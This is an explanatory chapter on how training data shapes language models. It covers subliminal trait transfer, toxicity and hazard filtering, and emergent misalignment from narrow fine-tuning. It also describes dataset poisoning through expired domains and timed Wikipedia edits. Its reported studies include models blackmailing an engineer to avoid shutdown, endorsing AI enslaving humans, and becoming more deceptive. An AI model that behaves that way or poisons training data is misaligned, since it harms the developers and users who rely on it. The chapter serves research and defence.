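These shares are a reasonable place to start testing, but a different generator or set of source pages could change them. Niklaus and colleagues found that the choice of original text to mix in also substantially affected the results.

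### What a checker adds

In the bell-curve example, each model is trained on the previous model's mistakes because nothing removes them. A proof checker or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code gives the right output) can remove mistakes using information that did not come from the model.

Developers can filter one model's output to train the next model on data that is much better than the first model's average output. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 200 are correct. If unit tests pass every correct program and 2% of the incorrect ones, 216 remain, and 93% of those are correct. For a formally stated theorem, a sound proof checker rejects every wrong proof.

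The 16 wrong programs that remain have faults that the tests missed, and a model trained on them may learn to write more programs with the same faults. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this trade-off for linear models. Whether checked data helps depends on the number of synthetic examples, how strictly the checker selects them, and the checker's bias. A checker also cannot restore variety. Problems that the model never solves contribute no examples, so the training set tilts towards easy problems.

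Checking matters less when the purpose is to teach a format, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on wrong solutions.

### Traits that pass through neutral text

Even correct and apparently neutral text can carry over traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

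The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. The teacher's preference comes with small changes in how it picks numbers. When a student that started with the same parameters learns to imitate those choices, its parameters move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. In a model with different parameters, the same adjustment has other side effects. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

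*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning does not strictly require the student and teacher to share a base model. In one family of small models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the control group did. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% did. The median gain in preference for the target animal was 35 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 without one.

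Filtering by content cannot remove the effect, because no single list contains anything about the animal. At least part of the signal comes from how often the teacher picks each number across thousands of lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any information in their order. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the same family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, so the order of the numbers can matter too.

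Subliminal learning is fragile in many settings. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues also found that it was typically absent when they trained all the parameters, though regularisation could bring it back. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the basic procedure had a meaningful effect in only one of four models and did not pass on more complex opinions.

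A developer can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by using a generator from a different model family. Tang and colleagues saw a preference pass between different models in 26 of 30 pairs when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its finished text.

A model can also pass on a hidden trait without supplying any training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own answers while another model scored them, and the scores alone could pass on the judge's trait. Proof checkers and unit tests have no such preferences to pass on.

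## Deciding whether to remove toxic and dangerous text

A developer may want to remove even accurate, well-written text because of what a model could do after learning from it. A model that never sees racial abuse in pretraining produces less of it, but may also be worse at recognising it and harder to steer away from producing it. The case for removing dangerous technical knowledge is stronger. Researchers still disagree about whether to remove text that describes misbehaving AI.

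### What a toxicity filter costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored each document with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. The classifier sometimes marks neutral text as toxic. They removed the documents above a chosen score, trained a model on the rest and fine-tuned it for each test.

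| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic output and were the worst at identifying toxic text. They were also worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Having less training text may explain part of this decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised question-answering scores. Models trained without that 8% were also the best at identifying toxicity on every test set.

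Toxic text can be high quality. Books in the Pile scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Leaving them out cut the data by 7%, toxic output by 6.2% and the question-answering score by 2.7%. Filtering out low-quality pages increased toxic output, so a developer who tightens a quality filter should measure toxicity again.

Longpre and colleagues did not give their models the post-training that developers now use to teach assistants to avoid abusive text. For an assistant, the toxicity that remains after post-training matters more than the toxicity of the base model.

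### Why some toxic text may help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to detoxify later. In their account, a network computes a list of numbers for each token, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If there are more concepts than numbers, some directions have to overlap, so pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs others.

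They measured a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for directions along the same line. With N concepts and M numbers, the largest overlap in the whole set cannot be smaller than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

Li and colleagues used a toy model that represented each token with four numbers and had to learn 12 short repeating sequences, so the minimum possible entanglement was 0.43. They made some sequences rarer than the rest in the training data and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare sequences were more entangled than the others, but as they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. Li and colleagues reasoned that toxicity in a heavily filtered corpus is like a rare sequence, and that more examples should give it a more distinct direction.

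The researchers then trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with 1 billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps while keeping the amount of C4 text constant, and trained two models for each mixture. A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved general knowledge scores, and toxicity detection improved as the share rose.

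Li and colleagues tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text. Each probe used the activity of one attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The model with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, which matters more for steering.

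Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction, at one of three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to avoid toxic content, and training it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely (preference training). They measured toxicity with prompts from Toxigen, which concerns demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. In the table, higher toxicity scores are worse, and a higher loss means more damage to general language ability.

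| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
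| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment tested on both, it was less toxic than the clean model. Steering helped most at 10% 4chan text. Preference training worked about equally well at 10% and 15%, and less well at 20%.

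The steering results are less impressive when the models are compared at equal loss. At a loss of about 2.87, the model with 4chan text scored much better on Toxigen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering also made it much worse at modeling language, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. Preference training gives better evidence that toxic text helps, because it more than halved the RealToxicityPrompts score relative to the clean model at almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gained little from the toxic text, with Toxigen scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 10% model.

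Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model. With only 200 prompts, chance could explain a gap of this size.

### Whether the result carries over to large models

A 10% share is unlikely to be the right target for a much larger model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the share by experiment. One reason is that larger models represent each token with more numbers, which leaves more room to separate concepts. As the number of concepts grows, the minimum overlap in the formula approaches 1/√M, where M is the count of numbers per token. That limit is 0.03 for Olmo-1B, which uses 1,024 numbers per token, and 0.008 for a model that uses 16,384. These are theoretical minimums, and the actual overlap in the toy model was nearly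 twice its minimum.

Large corpora also contain far more toxic text in absolute terms. A 10% share in the experiment was a little over 2 billion tokens, while a share of only 0.1% in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 15 billion. The experiment could not show whether the share or the amount matters, since both rose together. If the amount matters, an ordinary web crawl probably contains enough toxic text already. The result therefore supports keeping some toxic text more strongly than it supports adding more.

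Post-training may also work better on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models learned from planted web comments to prefer one named entity over another. After identical fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Toxicity may behave differently, and these models are still small. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used models no larger than 1.5 billion parameters in their toxicity experiments.

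A developer can also keep toxic documents but change how they appear in training. One method labels each text with its toxicity, then asks the trained model for text with a non-toxic label. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this cut the Toxigen score to 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 30.1. Another method has a model rewrite only the toxic passages. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), this lowered the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older model, from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting keeps the rest of the document but removes the examples from which the model could learn to recognise abuse.

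### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model can generate abuse without having been trained on any particular fact, because it can assemble insults from ordinary language. Instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure, however, depend on precise details that appear in few documents, so removing those documents leaves the model with much less to reconstruct the details from.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of dangerous text with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge with questions about biology that relates to biological weapons but is not itself dangerous. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. In the two-stage version, documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The classifier used less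 than 1% of the computing needed to train the language model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% in pretraining and 9% in mid-training. The developers replaced the removed text to keep the total amount the same. When the test scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, though a filter this broad may have effects that standard tests miss.

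The main advantage of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it, and existing post-training safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related biology text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also undid one leading post-training safeguard, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

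The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The text collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they say truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. A post-training safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. A model with a search tool can therefore regain some of what the filter removed, although its user could often run the same search.

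O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to mid-training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure can help a model control a tendency, such as abusiveness, whereas a model doesn't learn facts it never encounters. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly with toxicity and dangerous knowledge in the same large models.

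### What laboratories have reported

Anthropic researchers tested a similar filter on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was already weak on these subjects, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the filter would remove from a highly capable model.

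Of the classifiers tested, a large model that followed written instructions did best on synthetic test documents, narrowly ahead of a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. But when the researchers used the large model to check the small one's selections, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's scores on the dangerous questions, probably because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. Developers should therefore judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data.

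OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for two downloadable models, states that the company reused filters from its earlier GPT-4o model to remove harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, from their training data. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their normal weight. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention such filters rarely give details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

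A more selective method removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge than filtering whole documents. The method became more effective as models grew, in tests up to about 7 billion parameters. However, its classifier selects tokens related to a subject, so the method also removes some harmless knowledge.

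### Text about misbehaving AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Some researchers worry that models learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the model.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled pretraining test of this idea. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. For one set of scenarios, they had generated matching training documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The second set came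 from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the textbook scenarios. The filter removed about 9% of pretraining documents, including neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement from 45% to 31% may not come only from removing stories about misbehaviour. Each condition also had only one training run.

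All four models then went through the same post-training. When given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, much as Li and colleagues' models became easier to detoxify after training on toxic text. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

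In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested the same kind of documents on a larger and more realistic system in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained three versions of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the versions differed as expected, but less than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the first two versions behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

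Some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on expectations from pretraining. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

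The two laboratories may have got different results because their texts and later training differed. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, and its later training reinforced that behaviour. In a separate test of three scenarios, only 3 million tokens of example conversations giving users careful advice about ethical dilemmas reduced misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%. Neither laboratory removed text about AI from pretraining, so the evidence for removal still comes mainly from Tice and colleagues' comparison.

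AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually needs very prominent text and little or no later training against the behaviour. The group publishes scenarios about AI, so it has a stake in the question, but OpenAI's results support its view. DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, whose work inspired Tice and colleagues' study, called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

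### Choosing what to remove

The decision depends on the model's purpose and on whether outsiders can change its parameters.

| Content | What removal buys | What it costs | Whether post-training can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and threats, for a general assistant | Less toxic output from the base model | Weaker recognition of abuse and, with strict filters, slightly worse question answering | Largely yes; in small models, preference training worked better after some exposure |
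| The same text, for a model that detects abuse | Little of use | Examples the model needs | No; the developer should keep the text |
| Hazardous technical details, for a downloadable model | Ignorance that is hard to reverse | Under 1% extra computing for the classifier, up to 9% of documents, and some harmless knowledge | No; fine-tuning quickly undoes most safeguards |
| The same details, for a model that only its developer can modify | Protection if a user gets past the model's refusals | The same | Partly; refusals and monitoring help, and removal adds another barrier |
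| Stories and articles about misbehaving AI | Fewer misaligned choices in one small-model comparison | About 9% of documents with a broad filter, including useful knowledge about AI | Probably; good examples and explanations have stronger support than removal |

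## How small sets of bad examples change behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand bad examples, which would be a negligible share of a pretraining corpus, can change its answers even on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers have produced this effect with insecure code, wrong medical advice and risky financial tips, though not in every model they tried.

### Why each fine-tuning example counts for more

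*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares open models trained on 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples with 300 tokens each has 1.8 million tokens, less than a millionth of even the smallest of those totals.

Each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. A pretraining batch mixes unrelated documents, so the adjustments from a few faulty programs have little influence. In fine-tuning, every example in the batch can have the same fault. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 insecure programs in 43 steps, so each step averaged the adjustments from about 125 examples, all pushing the model in the same direction. Fine-tuning also comes near the end of training, so little or no later text counteracts it.

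Training on a small set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour beyond the task in those examples, because the loss covers only the examples in the set. If all of them are insecure programs, a model can lower its loss by learning to write insecure code or by becoming more harmful in general, since both changes make such programs more probable. The set contains no ordinary conversations, where general harmfulness would raise the loss.

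### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they called emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of coding tests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and recommended violence to someone who wanted everyday advice.

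On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The choice of questions raised these figures. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show similar behaviour. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show similar behaviour either. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so testing only for refusals could miss the problem.

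The most informative control used the same insecure programs but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Training on this version did not lead to similar misalignment, so the faulty code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent implied by the answers. Supplying insecure code on request is helpful, but giving it without warning to someone who wanted working code looks malicious.

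The user's request could matter so much because it affects how far becoming malicious would lower the model's loss. Suppose a helpful assistant would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user 1% of the time, and a malicious one would do so 80% of the time. Each example of this is then 80 times as probable for a malicious assistant. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would supply it nearly every time, so becoming malicious would hardly lower the loss.

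Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by training on number sequences generated by a model told to be evil. This resembles subliminal learning, except that many of the numbers had obvious bad associations, such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. It also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on earlier post-training.

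### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The researchers proposed that the bad examples strengthen a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

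To find out what had changed inside the fine-tuned models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had especially strong control over misalignment. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

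One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from pretraining text, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of models rewarded for wrong answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona account, but the stories that activate a feature did not necessarily create it.

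*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes further support from Soligo and colleagues, who found similar internal directions in separately fine-tuned models and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. This does not show whether the same components cause the behaviour in each model. Other researchers emphasise the intent that the data implies, or properties of the training process. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. The persona and intent explanations are compatible, since implied intent could determine which character the training strengthens.

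### How many bad examples it took

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were wrong, but for code, it appeared only at 75% (4,500). The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who can see a model's internal activity might therefore notice a problem before it shows in the answers.

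The same researchers reversed most of the effect with very little good data. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model's misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Good data from another field may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned.

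Later work casts doubt on how lasting such repairs are. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then seemed to repair it with about 40 good examples. The model even stayed aligned when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but particular contexts could still trigger some of it.

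### Which results held up in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, using 240 new test prompts. They then tried 12 open models, comparing each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models they tested, possibly in part because the medical examples are closer to the test questions about harm and safety.

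They also found that models often learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the coding task. Stopping early never worked for models trained on medical advice. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about stopping early, because in their runs the coding skill kept improving after misalignment began. Stopping early is also of limited use to a developer who doesn't know that the data is bad, since the model still learns to write insecure code.

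Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour. They measured each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. If the rate of deception rises from 50% to 70%, the shift is 0.4, because the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points. The evaluation left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

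| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least on average, but Gemma-4 still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8 may have changed little because the training method adjusted a small add-on that left some of this model's main components untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by nearly 7 points. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

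Model size had no clear effect in this comparison, but Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models. Their result came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, while the largest model in the table has 70 billion. These replications used GPT-4o and open models, so they don't show how strongly the best closed models of late 2026 would react.

### Training on junk posts

Ordinary social-media posts can also damage a model if a developer trains it on them alone. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter/X posts. They defined junk as posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, shares and replies in total. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no likes, shares or replies. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions.

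The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. The tests cover school science questions with written reasoning, the use of information in long texts, and resistance to harmful requests. A higher risk score means less resistance.

| Junk share of the posts | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
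| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Making 20% of the training data junk made almost no difference. Raising the share from 0% to 100% lowered Llama's science score by 15 points, but lowered the other models' scores by only 4 to 7. Most of Llama's additional mistakes came from answering without reasoning first. After further training on 50,000 instructions, its science score was still about 17 points below the original model's.

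The junk posts were short and the comparison posts long, so the results may partly reflect length. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the long-text score fell by 17 points, nearly as much as in the full experiment. Selecting by popularity alone lowered the science score by 17 points, so length does not explain all the damage.

Continued training can also do harm when the text isn't junk. The same amount of ordinary filtered web text lowered the science score from 77.2 to 66.6, about half as much as junk did. The web text barely affected the long-text score, but a random sample of posts lowered that score to 76.4. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to a tenth shrank the long-text gap between models trained on junk and on comparison posts from 19 points to 4.

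When a language model sorted the posts by content instead, including 20% good posts removed the loss in science scores. The risk score was about 84 whether the model trained on all good or all bad posts, so the extra training had weakened its safeguards in both cases. A test of a 70-billion-parameter model found a 5-point drop on science questions, but the test had no comparison run on clean text.

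These results suggest that updating a finished model with a narrow stream of posts is risky. They don't show that such posts harm a model when they are a small part of a varied pretraining corpus. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate much worse text in that setting.

### Checks for anyone fine-tuning

The developer should start by reading a random sample of the examples. If 5% of the set is bad, a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of containing no bad examples. If a sample of 300 contains none, the developer can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the set is bad. This works only if the reviewers can recognise a bad answer, and spotting subtle errors in health advice or code may take a specialist. Each supplier's data needs its own sample, because one supplier's bad examples may barely raise the rate for the whole set.

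After fine-tuning, the developer should test the model on subjects outside the training data, with some questions in the same format as the training examples. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code revealed misalignment in models that had seemed unaffected. The tests should cover several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the usual eight questions but still increased discrimination. Tests of ordinary ability can show whether bad answers come from confusion rather than misalignment.

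The developer should also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on clean data, using the same requests, correct answers of similar length and the same training settings. Without this second copy, the developer can't tell harm caused by the doubtful examples from harm that any fine-tuning would cause. In the junk-post experiment, the model trained on junk posts had a risk score 27 points higher than the original model's, but only 21 points higher than that of the model trained on the comparison posts. The developer should train each version at least twice, because three of the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned in only one of two runs.

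If the doubtful data turns out to be harmful, the safest remedy is to remove the bad examples and fine-tune the original model again. Training the damaged model on good examples may only hide the problem, and repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute when there are only a few thousand examples.

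## How manipulated text gets into training data

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers put the bad examples into the training set themselves. An outsider has to place text where a developer will copy it, and the text must then get through extraction and filtering. Researchers have measured the cost or the odds of success for several ways of doing this. They know much less about real campaigns, partly because a false page can also mislead a chatbot through live web search, without changing the model.

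### Expired web addresses

Many image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image. The images stay on their original sites because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the old caption.

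In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked up the domains in several popular datasets and priced the ones for sale. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images. In one test, 1,000 manipulated images were enough to change a model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time.

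| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

Older lists are generally more vulnerable because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had lapsed in that time.

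The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. After their warning, the makers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of the images, which let a downloader reject changed files. The prices date from 2022 and 2023, so anyone who uses an address list now should recheck its domains.

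Once a corpus that stores page text, such as Common Crawl, has copied a page, this attack can't change that copy. But a domain's new owner can still change what the next crawl collects.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. But developers train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule. If the copying program reaches an article between a bad edit and its removal, the bad version stays in that copy permanently.

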